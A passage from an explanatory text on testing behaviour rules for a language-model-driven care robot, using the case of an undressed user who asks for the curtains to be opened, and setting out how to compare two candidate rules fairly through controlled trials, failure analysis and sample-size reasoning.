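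The constitutions don't resolve such conflicts. One set of 18 rules generated from images requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, respect the privacy of others and avoid causing distress. When an undressed user asks for open curtains, the first rule supports opening them and the second may support refusing. The set has no "unless" clause to settle which rule takes priority, so the outcome depends on the model and may vary from one day to the next. A yes-or-no label would reveal little about the decision, since it can't distinguish a robot that refuses and explains from one that just refuses, or the warning under candidate 4 from the silence under candidate 3.

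A team could instead write its own questions, varying the user's clothing, the user's distress and the window. It could ask future users as well as carers to judge each response, and record how their judgements split. Where they disagree, the team could then see which side the model's answers match.

### A fair test of two rule sets

To compare candidates 1 and 4, a team should change the curtain rule and keep everything else that affects the result the same:

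| Keep the same | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| robot, sensors and detector cutoffs | a better detector makes its rule look better |
| shared rules | one candidate meets a conflict that the other avoids |
| language model, prompt and question | a change of wording looks like an effect of the rule |
| situations and how common they are | one candidate gets more distressed users |
| participants and judges | one group minds exposure more than the other |
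| definitions of the values and limits on harm | the team adjusts the standard to suit the winner |

The easiest way to keep the situations the same is to record them once and play them back to each candidate. Any difference in what the robot does then comes from the rule, as long as the team repeats each run often enough to allow for random variation. But recordings can't react to the robot, so only a trial with live people can show whether a calm user becomes distressed when the robot refuses them. In a live trial, half the participants should start with each candidate, because someone who has just been refused may judge the next response differently.

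Testing both rules on the same equipment can be unfair. Candidate 1 doesn't need emotion recognition, so a robot using that rule could be sold without it. If the team keeps emotion recognition running in both trials, the comparison misses one of candidate 1's advantages. The team should first test both rules on identical robots to measure the effect of the rules alone, and then test each rule on the robot that people would get.

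The results should also report separately whether the robot recognised the situation, whether it followed the rule, and whether people were affected as the tags predicted, because a single success rate would not show which of these failed. If the robot refuses a distressed user because it classified them as calm, the detector needs improving. If it recognises the distress and still refuses, the fault is in the software. If it warns the user and opens the curtains, and the user becomes more upset, the rule or its tags are wrong.

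Ruling out rare, serious errors takes many trials. If the robot correctly recognises 30 distressed people in a row, it could still be missing about 10% of them (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. It would be wrong to make 300 people panic for a test, so the team would have to use actors and, with permission, recordings of real distress, though actors may be easier to read than someone who goes quiet when distressed.

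Volunteers don't have to undress, because they can wear swimwear while the engineers tell the robot to treat them as undressed. Afterwards, they can describe how they felt when the robot opened the curtains or refused to. Some of the volunteers should be people who need help getting dressed. The clothing detector has to be tested separately.
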